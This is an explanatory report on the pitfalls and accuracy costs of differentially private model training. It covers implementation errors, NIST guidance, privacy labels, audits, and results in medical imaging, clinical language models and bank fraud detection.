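The privacy proof assumes that a man's record affects only his own gradient, which clipping then limits. The weights that the model gives to HIV-positive men break this assumption. Each city sets its weight by dividing its number of HIV-negative men by its number of HIV-positive men. Vilnius had 88 HIV-negative and 4 HIV-positive men, so its weight was 22. One more HIV-positive man would lower the weight to 17.6, which would change the gradients of the other four. Batch normalisation, a common component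 of neural networks, causes a similar problem because it rescales each record using the other records in its batch. Rahman and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats each record separately. Automated tuning can also add a calculation that the privacy accounting omits. The RLDP controller, for example, uses gradients before noise is added.

Software can also drop part of the training method without an error message. HIV-PrivFed uses a penalty to keep each city's model close to the shared one. Programmers usually add such a penalty to the loss. But Opacus, the widely used privacy library in this study, replaces the total gradient with the noisy sum of the per-record gradients, which discards the penalty. The researchers confirmed this with a numerical check and moved the penalty to a later step. The penalty made no difference to accuracy in their experiments, but a team that relied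 on one could publish results for a method it had not actually run.

Implementations can also protect the wrong unit of privacy. DP-SGD software normally clips each training example separately and does not track which examples belong to the same person. In the HIV survey, each man had one record, so this was not a problem. If a hospital ran the same code on 20 notes per patient, the reported ε would apply only to a single note, not to all of a patient's notes together.

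Even specialists can misread the unit. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of mobility data whose unit was stated so unclearly that other privacy researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed. The people behind the release had to publish a clarification. One expert interviewed for the paper said that companies sometimes promise protection for each user when they mean each device. A bank customer who uses both a phone and a laptop would then have a weaker guarantee than the bank believes.

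The way the software forms batches can also invalidate the reported ε. HIV-PrivFed selected each man for a batch independently at random, as its accountant requires. The *JUMP* study used fixed-size batches instead and reported the mismatch. Staff who don't know the difference could miss such a mismatch, because the same code would run normally and print an ε that looked just as precise.

A privacy guarantee with a correct proof can also fail because of how computers store numbers. The blog post *Why Floating-Point Numbers are Leaking Your Data* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm has a valid proof and passes all its tests, but still lets an attacker find the ZIP codes where customers spend the most. The proof assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer can represent only certain numbers. As a simplified example, suppose a noise generator can produce only multiples of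 0.2. A true total of 1,000.0 then always gives a result with an even last digit, and 1,000.1 always gives an odd one. However large the noise is, the last digit reveals which of the two totals was correct. This is probably much harder to exploit in a fine-tuned model, which mixes the noise from hundreds of steps, than in a published total.

Outsiders can't check for these errors if key settings are missing, as in many of the medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed. Rahman and colleagues add that many reports give only a noise multiplier or a target ε. A noise multiplier alone is almost useless to a reader, since the same σ = 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 3.7 at the large hospital and 92.9 in Bucharest.

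### What the NIST guidelines can prevent

The main official US guidance on such mistakes is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST Special Publication 800-226. NIST released a draft in December 2023, in response to an executive order on AI, and the final version in March 2025. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines are meant to help a buyer evaluate such a promise.

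Near and colleagues arrange the factors a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe privacy hazards, common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. The draft by Near and Darais (2023) starts with the guarantee itself, including ε and the unit of privacy. It then covers the algorithms and their effects on accuracy and bias, and finally the conditions of deployment, such as who must be trusted, how the software generates noise, who can access the stored data and how the organisation collects them. Even a good ε depends on the other factors, because the noise in a hospital's model does not protect patients if someone steals their original records.

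The draft is particularly useful for comparing guarantees. It describes two systems with the same ε but different δ, and two with the same ε and δ but different units of privacy, and explains that the guarantees in each pair can't be directly compared. A purchasing manager who had read this would know to ask whether a vendor's ε = 2 applied to each note or to each patient, which requires no mathematics and could expose one of the most serious errors.

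Near and Darais also compare differential privacy with cryptography, since both are easy to get wrong, and advise using existing libraries where possible. This protects well against home-made noise generators and faulty accounting code, but it would not have been enough for HIV-PrivFed, which already used an established library, Opacus. Opacus calculated the right ε for each city, but somebody had to run a separate accountant for every site, keep it running through all 30 rounds, report the worst result, and notice the weights and averages that did not pass through the library.

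Gary Howarth, one of the NIST scientists behind the guidelines, says that small groups stand out more and may need more noise, which is consistent with the Bucharest case. He also says that there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations have to decide each time. The guidelines include flow charts, interactive tools and sample code to help with that decision. But according to the draft, they are a first step towards standards that could later support certification. A vendor that says it follows the guidelines is therefore describing its own practice, and the buyer still needs someone who can check it.

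Better tools could take over some of this work. In *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues tested PSI, a tool that lets researchers release differentially private statistics without expertise in computer science, statistics or privacy. They then improved the features that had confused people in the test. Ngong, Stenger and colleagues later evaluated the usability of several differential privacy tools with data practitioners. A tool for releasing statistics can set the amount of noise itself because it controls the whole calculation. Fine-tuning is harder to automate because only the hospital can specify which notes belong to which patient and what else it calculates from the records.

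### What a privacy label would reveal

Dibia and colleagues propose a standard label for differential privacy, similar to the nutrition label on food. To find out what it should contain, they interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations between May and August 2024. All had at least five years' experience, and most had helped build government or industry systems. The published version is in the 2026 volume of *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*.

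The experts wanted the label to cover more than ε. Their answers fell into nine groups, including δ, the unit of privacy, accuracy, the training settings, who handles the raw data and the results of any attacks. Seven of the 12 said people often overlook the unit of privacy, and four said the same of training settings and measures of accuracy. Dibia and colleagues note that existing deployment registries, which grew out of the Epsilon Registry proposal, do not always state the unit explicitly. A compulsory field for it on the label would expose the omission, and might make a company realise it had never decided whether the unit was a user or a device.

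Most of the experts liked a design with two layers, in which a short summary leads to technical details for those who want them. For HIV-PrivFed, a summary based on the intended values would have read "ε = 1, one participant", which looks excellent, and readers could have found the problem only in the technical layer. One expert thought that clipping bounds might be redundant in that layer because the label already states the guarantee. That is correct for the clipping bound, which has no effect on ε, but a reader who wants to check the guarantee needs the noise multiplier, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of records at each site. A label with only the training settings that Dibia and colleagues give as examples (clipping bounds, noise multipliers and batch sizes) would lack the last two, so the reader still could not check the guarantee.

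A label also can't determine which values are acceptable. Five experts considered ε values of 4 or below to be common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 is basically no privacy, while another would accept up to 20 for data with many variables. They differed even more on δ. One suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, and another suggested 1/(n log n). For 10,000 patients, these formulas give 0.01 and about 0.00001. At 0.01, an expected 100 patients would be exposed in the worst case.

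One of the experts argued that a public label might not need to include δ, since there is more agreement about it than about ε, but the range of answers in the same interviews suggests otherwise. Two experts wanted δ included because a large value can hide a weak system. A hospital manager who saw δ = 0.01 on a label would probably think it was small, so someone would still have to explain what it means for 10,000 patients.

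Dibia and colleagues have not yet tested their design with its intended users but plan to do so next. The experts agreed that it is still unclear how to explain these guarantees to the public. For now, the label is mainly a way for one specialist to give another the information needed to check a system.

### What an audit can disprove

A privacy audit attacks the finished model, so it can detect errors that are invisible in the documentation. Suppose an attack correctly flags a share a of the training members and wrongly flags a share b of non-members. The limit on membership inference from earlier sections can be rearranged to give a minimum value for ε:

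ε ≥ ln((a − δ) / b)

If an attack reliably flags 20% of members and only 1% of non-members, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. An accountant's figure of ε = 1 for this model would have to be wrong. The auditor can detect the error without knowing whether it came from the batches, the unit of privacy, the noise generator or an unnoticed use of the records.

The difficulty is that a and b are estimates. One way to measure them is to train the model repeatedly, including a specially designed record in the data half the time, and check whether the attack can distinguish the two cases. If the attack is right every time, ten runs of each kind are enough to show that ε is at least 1, with 95% confidence in each rate. Showing that ε is at least 4 takes about 165 runs of each kind, and at least 8 takes about 8,900.

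An audit can therefore refute a very strict privacy claim with fairly few training runs, but refuting a looser one takes many more. HIV-PrivFed's model is tiny, and the researchers trained it on a single processor core, so hundreds of runs would be realistic. For a language model that takes a day to train, even 20 runs would be expensive. Auditors can reduce the number of runs by planting many test records in the same run, though designing such a test takes more expertise.

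Rahman and colleagues ran a much simpler audit. Their attack guessed that a man was in the training data if the final model predicted his result well. They measured the attack's AUC on 1,427 members and 1,427 non-members.

| Model | Formal ε | Attack AUC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no privacy | No limit | 0.559 |
| Clipping without noise | No limit | 0.490 |
| σ = 0.5 | 224.1 | 0.488 |
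| σ = 0.8 | 92.9 | 0.485 |
| σ = 27.3 | 1.0 | 0.471 |

The attack could barely distinguish a model with ε = 1 from one with no noise. A hospital that relied on this audit would have concluded that all the clipped models were safe and missed that the budget was 22 times larger than intended. The researchers call the attack weak and say that its failure does not demonstrate privacy.

The comparison may also have been slightly biased against the attacker. About 17% of the men in the training data were HIV-positive, compared with 11% in the test data, because the training half left out so many HIV-negative men. If the model predicts HIV-positive men less well, members will tend to look like non-members, which could explain why several results are below 0.5. An auditor would need to match the two groups before concluding anything from the attack.

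The experts Dibia and colleagues interviewed disagreed more about how to present attacks than about their value. Two thought attack results would help both the public and specialists, because an actual attack is easier to understand than an abstract bound. One of the two also warned of "privacy theater", because an average result can hide the people at greatest risk.

### Which errors still need a specialist

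| Error | What can catch it | What still takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring ε from the noise multiplier | An accountant run with the actual settings | Accounting for each site, and redesigning the training if ε is too large |
| Protecting notes instead of patients | A checklist or label that asks for the unit | Sampling and clipping by patient |
| Batches that do not match the accountant | A library that handles both together | Checking any custom training code |
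| Calculations that use records without noise | An audit, if the leak is large | Tracing everything the project computes from the records |
| Floating-point flaws | A library with a secure noise generator | Confirming that the project uses it |
| Blaming noise for a poor learning rate | A test run with clipping and no noise | Tuning again without an uncounted use of private data |
| Missing δ or accounting method | A label or registry entry | Judging whether the values are acceptable |

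A hospital's own staff could do most of what the middle column describes, given good software and a checklist. For a standard project, an outside specialist might then only need to review the design before training and the code and settings afterwards. Calculations without noise are the hardest to delegate, because they can appear whenever someone adds a new step. One expert interviewed by Dibia and colleagues, drawing on past deployments, said that errors often come from how an organisation manages its data rather than from the private calculation itself. For example, a data manager who has never seen the privacy proof may add an average or a weight, and the specialist who knows the proof may never learn of it.

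## What differential privacy costs in medical AI

HIV-PrivFed lost nearly all its value once its noise matched a strict privacy budget, but it trained on only 1,427 men. Many other medical models have lost much less. A scoping review by Mohammadi and colleagues gives the widest view of these models, mapping the range of results without pooling them into an average effect. The reviewers searched four databases on 1 March 2025 and found 2,600 distinct records, 51 of which reported experiments that combined differential privacy with deep learning on medical data. Reference lists and preprints added 23 more studies, for 74 in total.

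Models trained near ε = 10 often scored close to the same models trained without differential privacy, while those trained near ε = 1 often scored well below them. The size of this drop depended heavily on the kind of data.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 90% | 84% (ε = 0.5) | 87% (ε = 7.9) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69% | About 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
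| Synthetic health records | AUC | 80% | 66% (ε = 1) | 68% (ε = 10) |

Each row can be compared with its own non-private score, but AUC, where 50% is guessing, can't be compared with accuracy. The X-ray model lost 3 points at the looser privacy budget and the skin model lost 8. For the synthetic records, a budget ten times larger recovered only 2 of the 14 lost points.

The finding about ε = 10 holds often, but not always. A model for intensive-care data fell from 88% accuracy to 78% at ε = 10, and one for brain scans also lost 10 points at ε = 5.6. In one study of tissue images, accuracy was 82% without privacy, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10, even though ε = 10 is the looser privacy budget. Chance or poorly chosen settings can evidently affect accuracy as much as the budget does, and few of the studies tested enough values of ε to separate these effects.

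### Why large image collections lose less

The chest X-ray figures in the table come from *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024). Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh is also an author of the review, so the two papers are not independent. The researchers trained one model on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German university hospital to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the right lung, and another on 975 abdominal CT scans to detect a form of pancreatic cancer.

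| ε | AUC, 153,502 X-rays | AUC, 975 CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| About 8 | 87.4% | 99.3% |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 86.8% |

The cancer was easy to detect in these scans, so the CT model lost almost no accuracy at ε = 8. At ε = 0.29 it lost 12.9 points, about twice as much as the X-ray model.

Dataset size explains part of this. At σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is typically about the clipping bound, C, whatever the batch size. Suppose 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease. In a batch of 1,000 records, they supply about ten gradients, which can together push the model up to 10C in a shared direction. In a batch of 100, they supply about one gradient, which can push it by at most C, roughly the size of the noise. Mixed data cause a similar problem. If images from different scanners pull the model in different directions, their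 gradients partly cancel while the noise stays the same.

Some of the loss of accuracy on rare diseases follows directly from the privacy guarantee, which limits how much one patient's data can affect the model. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, one patient can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 2.7, while five patients can change it by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. A model can therefore learn something from five patients with the same rare disease, but very little from one. At ε = 0.1, 50 patients would be needed to reach the same limit of 148.

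The two models also differed in ways unrelated to size. The X-ray model was pretrained on 210,652 other chest X-rays, while the CT model had no such pretraining. The CT guarantee covers a whole patient, but the X-ray guarantee covers one image, and the hospital had about four images per patient. In the row where ε is 1.06, adding the ε for each image gives a patient with four X-rays a total of about 4. The true ε for the CT model may also be higher than reported. The paper calculates the sampling rate as 512 out of all 1,625 scans, but training used only 975, so the rate is too low if each batch held 512 scans.

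### Which patients lose the most

If clipping and noise hide small groups, a private model should lose the most accuracy on the patients least represented in its training data, but researchers have rarely checked whether it does. Only five of the 74 studies in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues compared patient groups, nearly always by age, sex or race one at a time. One found that privately training a model for speech disorders harmed some age groups more than others.

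The X-ray results only partly fit this expectation. At ε = 7.89, the model's AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion and by 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung, although the test set contained 3,275 cases of each. Across the eight findings, the number of cases had almost no correlation with the drop in AUC (r = 0.06). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that diagnostic difficulty matters more, because the findings that the ordinary model diagnosed worst tended to lose the most (r = 0.44). With only eight findings, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Even the rarer findings had thousands of examples, so these results do not show that the number of cases is unimportant for a disease with only 20.

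The results by age are similar. Less than 3% of the training images came from patients under 30, yet the model did best on that group, probably because their X-rays are clearer and they have fewer other illnesses.

| ε | AUC, under 30 | AUC, 80 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.5 points |
| 7.89 | 89.7% | 85.5% | 4.2 points |
| 0.29 | 86.5% | 81.3% | 5.2 points |

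The paper concludes that private training largely does not increase discrimination. Its main measure is the difference in accuracy between a group and other patients. For people over 80, this difference was −2.7 points without privacy, −2.9 at ε = 7.89 and −1.6 at ε = 0.29, so the strictest budget narrowed the gap. But the gap in AUC grew by half over the same range. The two measures probably give different results because accuracy depends on the cut-off for calling an image positive and AUC does not. The paper's conclusion holds up well for moderate budgets, but at strict ones it depends on which measure the hospital cares about.

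The small CT dataset showed a clearer difference in accuracy between age groups under privacy. Without privacy, the model's accuracy for each age quartile was within 2 points of its accuracy for the other patients. At ε = 0.29, it was 9.0 points higher for the youngest quartile than for the other patients, and 9.5 points lower for the third quartile. The third quartile had only 79 test patients, so the exact size of its gap is uncertain.

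Better tuning may not stop private training from treating groups unequally. Earlier research had suggested that this happens mainly when engineers reuse settings from ordinary training, but *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), which is not specifically about medicine, tested that claim and could not confirm it. A hospital would therefore have to measure the results for each group even after careful tuning.

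### What a better starting point recovers

A model already trained on X-rays needs to learn less from the private records, so noise should harm it less. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in four countries (*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, 2026). They compared five sets of starting weights for the same 49.5-million-parameter network, using privacy budgets of at most 1, 3, 6 and 9. They fine-tuned the network to recognise five labels: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and no finding.

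With random weights, the network had no prior training. ImageNet is a collection of labelled everyday photographs, and DINOv3 is a model trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. The other two starting points were trained on 153,255 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a US research dataset, one normally and one with differential privacy at ε = 7.93. The table shows AUC averaged over the five datasets.

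| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| DINOv3 web images | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays, private | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |

A hospital would gain 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1 by pretraining its model on chest X-rays instead of photographs, compared with only 2.6 points without differential privacy. The model pretrained on chest X-rays lost less than a point when the privacy budget tightened from 9 to 1. Most of its loss came from using differential privacy at all, so a hospital in this position would have little reason to choose the looser budget.

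The smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images from Vietnam, benefited most. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on photographs reached 59.4% and the one pretrained on chest X-rays reached 90.5%. This is encouraging for smaller hospitals, although a clinic with 500 images would have far less data than this.

LoRA helped further. The researchers tried it on two datasets from three starting points and at two budgets, and it beat full fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 cases, by 4.3 points on average. Training only the last layer won in ten cases, with an average gain of 2.1 points. LoRA's gain was 10.0 points from photographs, 2.6 from chest X-rays and 0.3 from random weights. With chest X-rays as the starting point and ε ≤ 1, the results were:

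| Dataset | Private, all parameters | Private, LoRA | No privacy, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 90.5% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| CheXpert (US) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 83.5% |

LoRA therefore removed about half of the loss on both datasets. It did better here than in the language-model comparisons, where it sometimes did worse than training every parameter.

The experiment may exaggerate how badly the generic starting points do. The chest X-ray models had already learned to recognise the same five labels, and some did best after a single pass over the private data. The researchers also halved the learning rate for these models in private training, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the learning rate and the starting point. The models that started from photographs used an average of 99% of the ε ≤ 1 budget before reaching their best score, which suggests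 that some were still improving when training ended. Models that started from random weights reached only 63.9% even without privacy, another hint that the learning rate was low for training from scratch. A specialist might narrow the 15-point gap by retuning the learning rate.

Good pretraining also helped the patients for whom the model worked worst, usually those aged 70 or over. At ε ≤ 1, AUC in the worst group averaged 78.2% with pretraining on chest X-rays and 61.3% with pretraining on photographs. The gap between age groups widened from 3.9 to 4.4 points for the model pretrained on chest X-rays. The gap was narrowest, at 3.6 points, for the model that started from random weights, because it was close to guessing for everyone, so a hospital that looked only at the gap could choose the worst model in the study.

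Many hospitals will buy a model trained elsewhere, which changes the comparison because models trained without differential privacy also lose accuracy at a new site. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the private model pretrained on chest X-rays averaged 76.5% at ε ≤ 1. Without privacy, the averages for the four pretrained starting points ranged from 78.5% to 80.3%. Privacy therefore lowered accuracy at a new hospital by at most 3.8 points, compared with about 5 points when the training and test data came from the same source. However, on the German dataset, which comes mainly from intensive care, pretraining on chest X-rays did slightly worse than pretraining on photographs. The X-rays used for pretraining came from an emergency department, so a hospital can't assume that any collection of chest X-rays will be suitable.

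That collection also contains patients' data. Pretraining on it privately lowered performance by about 5 points, but the result still beat both generic initializations at ε ≤ 1 on all five datasets. All these guarantees cover single images, not whole patients.

### Medical text models

The results for medical language models are harder to interpret, partly because training can make a model's answers sound more like a doctor's without improving its medical knowledge. *PrivMedChat*, by Sudip Bhujel of the University of Kentucky, illustrates this. Bhujel started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a public collection of de-identified patient-doctor conversations, and trained in three stages, all using DP-SGD and LoRA. First, the model learned to imitate doctors' answers in 174,957 examples. Next, a second model learned to score answers from pairs in which the doctor's reply counted as better than one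 from a language model playing a non-expert. Finally, the first model was trained to give answers that the second model scored highly.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | PubMedQA, all questions | PubMedQA, answer "yes" | PubMedQA, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.3 | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 20.0 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | 25.3 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
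| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 24.5 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

Private training achieved about 70% of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in perplexity, measured on the doctors' actual replies. It achieved none of fine-tuning's improvement on PubMedQA, a test with 500 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, where always answering yes would score about 55%. The paper attributes the model's excess yes answers to the noise, but the model answered yes even more often before any training, so the noise seems to have kept training from fully correcting this bias.

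The paper's results contradict its claim that PrivMedChat had the lowest hallucination rates overall. Automatic checks flagged 1.4% to 3.0% of PrivMedChat's answers, compared with 0.8% of answers from a non-private model with the same kind of final stage and 1.0% from the original model. Each model gave 500 answers, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is three answers, too few to rank the models. Three other language models rated PrivMedChat's answers above those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, 2.86 to 2.40. They did not rate a non-private model that had gone through all three stages, so the extra stages could explain the difference. No clinician judged the answers.

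According to the paper's accounting table, each of the three stages also used the full stated budget. The paper's own formula adds the stages together, so the model reported as ε = 7 has a total ε of 21. The same table implies batches of four examples in the first stage, while another table gives 16 to 64. Either would be very small for private training, so a better-tuned run might have learned more at the same budget.

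Fine-tuning can also damage a medical model even without differential privacy. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on the medical dataset Asclepius. Its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 57.4% to 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 21.5% after private fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from fine-tuning on that dataset. Comparing only the two fine-tuned models would miss this and show only that privacy cut accuracy by a fifth.

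*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, from September 2026, measures factual errors more directly. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 articles on science and 124 on AI from after 2020, which the model could not have seen before fine-tuning. They then gave the model a title, had it write the article, and used software to split the text into single claims and check each against the real article.

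| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With private training, the model failed to learn most of what it would otherwise have learned. On the AI articles at ε = 8, it was slightly less accurate after private training than before, though the drop could be due to chance. Because the software's ratings are imperfect, five graduate students also checked claims from 30 articles. Among the better articles, they rated 51% of claims correct for the ordinary model and 43% for the model at ε = 16. The share of claims supported by the real article fell further, from 54% to 32%.

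Noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The model then fills gaps with false statements instead of leaving them empty. On the same topics, the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong, so PrivMedChat's improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that it gives better medical answers.

The researchers also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them, even after 900 appearances. The test had only 30 facts, and a large dataset needs less noise for the same ε, so a hospital's model could need far fewer repetitions. But the noise may still hide something like a rare drug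 reaction that appears in 20 patients' notes, even though no single patient's privacy depends on hiding it.

The study used no clinical records and tested no clinical tasks, so its error rates don't apply directly to a hospital. It found no significant loss of facts that the model had learned before private fine-tuning. Sorting notes into known categories may therefore be safer than writing discharge summaries full of specific facts. A hospital can train a model on its treatment guidelines without adding noise, because they contain no patient data.

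Noise can be added while training an intermediate model instead of the final one. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several ways to build a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical text. In the most promising one, a differentially private model with 3 billion parameters generated and labelled artificial notes, which were then used to train a model with 1 billion parameters. This second step is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget.

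### What loss a clinic could accept

Mohammadi and colleagues describe performance near ε = 10 as clinically acceptable, particularly in imaging, but they do not define a threshold. Their review also excludes the views of clinicians and patients. A fall in AUC from 87% to 82% means little to a doctor until someone converts it into missed diagnoses and false alarms.

The 2026 X-ray study reports enough to do this roughly. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a particular condition. The average rates across the five labels would give these results:

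| Model | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray start, no privacy | 19 | 197 |
| Chest X-ray start, ε ≤ 1 | 22 | 251 |
| ImageNet start, ε ≤ 1 | 33 | 368 |

With the better starting point, strict privacy leads to three more missed cases of pneumonia and 54 more false alarms. If the model is only used to set the order in which a radiologist reads the images, a missed case means a delay, which the clinic might accept. If nobody reads the images that the model labels normal, three more missed cases could be unacceptable. The clinic could lower the cut-off to miss fewer cases, but that would cause even more false alarms.

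The clinic should also compare the private model with what it would otherwise use. PrivMedChat did no better on PubMedQA than the model it started from, so on that evidence a clinic could skip the fine-tuning and expose no patient data. The private X-ray model is much easier to justify, at least where the alternative is a model that was never trained on X-rays.

Queries to a privately trained model are post-processing and use none of its privacy budget, so they should not count as a drawback in the comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this in their background section, but in their discussion they advise hospitals to limit each user's queries on the grounds that repeated queries use up the budget. A hospital that followed this advice might switch off a useful model for no privacy benefit.

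No single profession can judge the whole trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A radiologist knows how a missed finding harms a patient but probably can't tell whether a drop in accuracy came from the privacy budget or from a badly chosen learning rate. A privacy specialist can check that, and can say whether ε is defined per image or per patient, but has no special authority to decide how many missed cases are tolerable. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) call the choice of budget a matter of policy, which suggests that patients' representatives should take part too.

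The group also needs a statistician. On the CT scans, the private model at ε = 8 was not significantly worse than the ordinary one, but a test on 325 patients could easily miss a small difference. It is safer to decide in advance how many extra missed cases would be too many, then test enough patients to rule that out. If a model finds about 80% of cases, measuring that rate to within 3 points takes nearly 700 patients with the condition, and checking older patients separately takes nearly 700 more. A small clinic, which is likely to lose the most accuracy, will rarely have that many.

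Even a large test on stored images would not establish how using the model affects doctors and patients. The 2026 X-ray study used only past images, and it recommends a trial in clinical practice before deployment. Evidence from clinical use is scarce across the field. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies of federated learning in healthcare, some of which used differential privacy, and found that only a few reported real clinical deployment.

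## What differential privacy costs in fraud detection and credit scoring

Fraud models have far fewer examples of fraud to learn from, relative to the size of their data, than the chest X-ray models, which had thousands of examples of most findings. In the fraud and money-laundering datasets researchers have used to test differential privacy, criminal transactions make up 0.1% to 3.5% of the original records. Criminals also move money between banks, so each bank sees only part of the pattern. Lenders have to explain their decisions, and they retrain their models often because borrowers and fraudsters change their behaviour.

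### Why noise hides rare fraud

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks training a shared fraud model. The team came from NVIDIA, DeepTempo and the banks J.P. Morgan, BNY and RBC. Each simulated bank had 200,000 artificial payments, about 0.55% of them fraudulent, and the listed batch size was 64. At that rate, a batch contains an average of 0.35 fraudulent payments, and about 70% of batches contain none. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every batch, including those with no fraud to learn from.

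Clipping also weakens the usual ways to compensate for how rare fraud is. Engineers often give fraud cases more weight in the loss, which makes their gradients longer. But if a fraudulent payment's gradient is already at the clipping bound C, multiplying its weight by 100 has no effect, because DP-SGD shrinks the gradient back to C. Roth and colleagues used focal loss, which reduces the influence of payments the model classifies easily. This reduction still works under clipping because it shortens the gradients of ordinary payments.

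Copying the fraud cases weakens their privacy protection. If a bank makes 20 copies of a fraudulent payment and clips each copy's gradient separately to a limit of C, that payment can move the summed gradient by up to 20C, and the reported ε no longer holds for that payment.

*Decoupling Identity from Utility* (Ibikunle, Farnan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the US bank Capital One, also warns that too much noise degrades data on rare events. The paper, which reports no experiments, proposes using differential privacy only for summary statistics, such as how often customers make payments, and simulating a bank's customers from them. The bank can then add any number of simulated fraudsters without using more of the privacy budget. But someone has to invent the fraudsters' behaviour, and small errors from the noise can build up over the simulation, which runs for 720 steps in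 one existing simulator of this kind.

### Five simulated banks

Mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on, are a clear example of why banks might train fraud models together. The World Economic Forum's *How PETs help banks protect consumers from fraud without sharing personal data* describes a customer who receives $5,000 and withdraws $4,950 the next day. One bank can't tell whether this is fraud or payment of a large bill, but the same pattern at several banks would be much more suspicious.

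Roth and colleagues invented four types of fraud instead of simulating chains of payments like this. The types included a large payment from a new account and sudden activity in a dormant one, and no bank's training data contained all four. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The last column of the table converts F1 into missed frauds, assuming equal numbers of false alarms and missed frauds.

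| Training | Rounds | Mean F1 | Missed per 1,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, no privacy | 20 | 0.643 | 357 |
| Pooled data, no privacy | 20 | 0.925 | 75 |
| Federated, no privacy | 20 | 0.903 | 97 |
| Federated, no privacy | 100 | 0.920 | 80 |
| Federated, ε = 50 | 100 | 0.889 | 111 |
| Federated, ε = 10 | 100 | 0.879 | 121 |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 100 | 0.791 | 209 |

The paper's headline figure for federated learning, 0.903, comes from 20 rounds of training, but the private models trained for 100. The ε = 10 result should therefore be compared with the 100-round figure, 0.920, which makes the loss 4.1 points instead of 2.4. Under the same assumption, ε = 10 means about 50% more missed frauds and false alarms, and ε = 1 means about 2.6 times as many.

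Even at ε = 1, the shared model did much better than a bank training alone without privacy. The clinics in HIV-PrivFed gained nothing measurable from working together at ε = 8, but their largest site had only 127 men. Training alone also looked unusually bad in the fraud study because each bank's data had no examples of some of the four types of fraud, while a large bank has probably seen them all.

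The artificial fraud was also easy to recognise. The fraudulent new accounts were less than six hours old, while ordinary accounts were at least 12 weeks old. Dormant accounts had been inactive for at least 90 days, while ordinary ones had been active within about a week. A simple rule could separate these cases, yet the model at ε = 1 lost 13 points. Noise might harm the detection of real fraud more, because real fraudsters try to look like ordinary customers.

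Better settings might recover some of the loss. If the private runs kept the batch size of 64, raising it to about 4,000 would probably cut the total noise over the run by roughly three quarters at ε = 10 and a quarter at ε = 1, based on the Gaussian accountant's formula. The ordinary model stabilised within three to five rounds, so a private run much shorter than 100 rounds might also have needed less noise. A real bank would have far more than 200,000 payments, which would also help.

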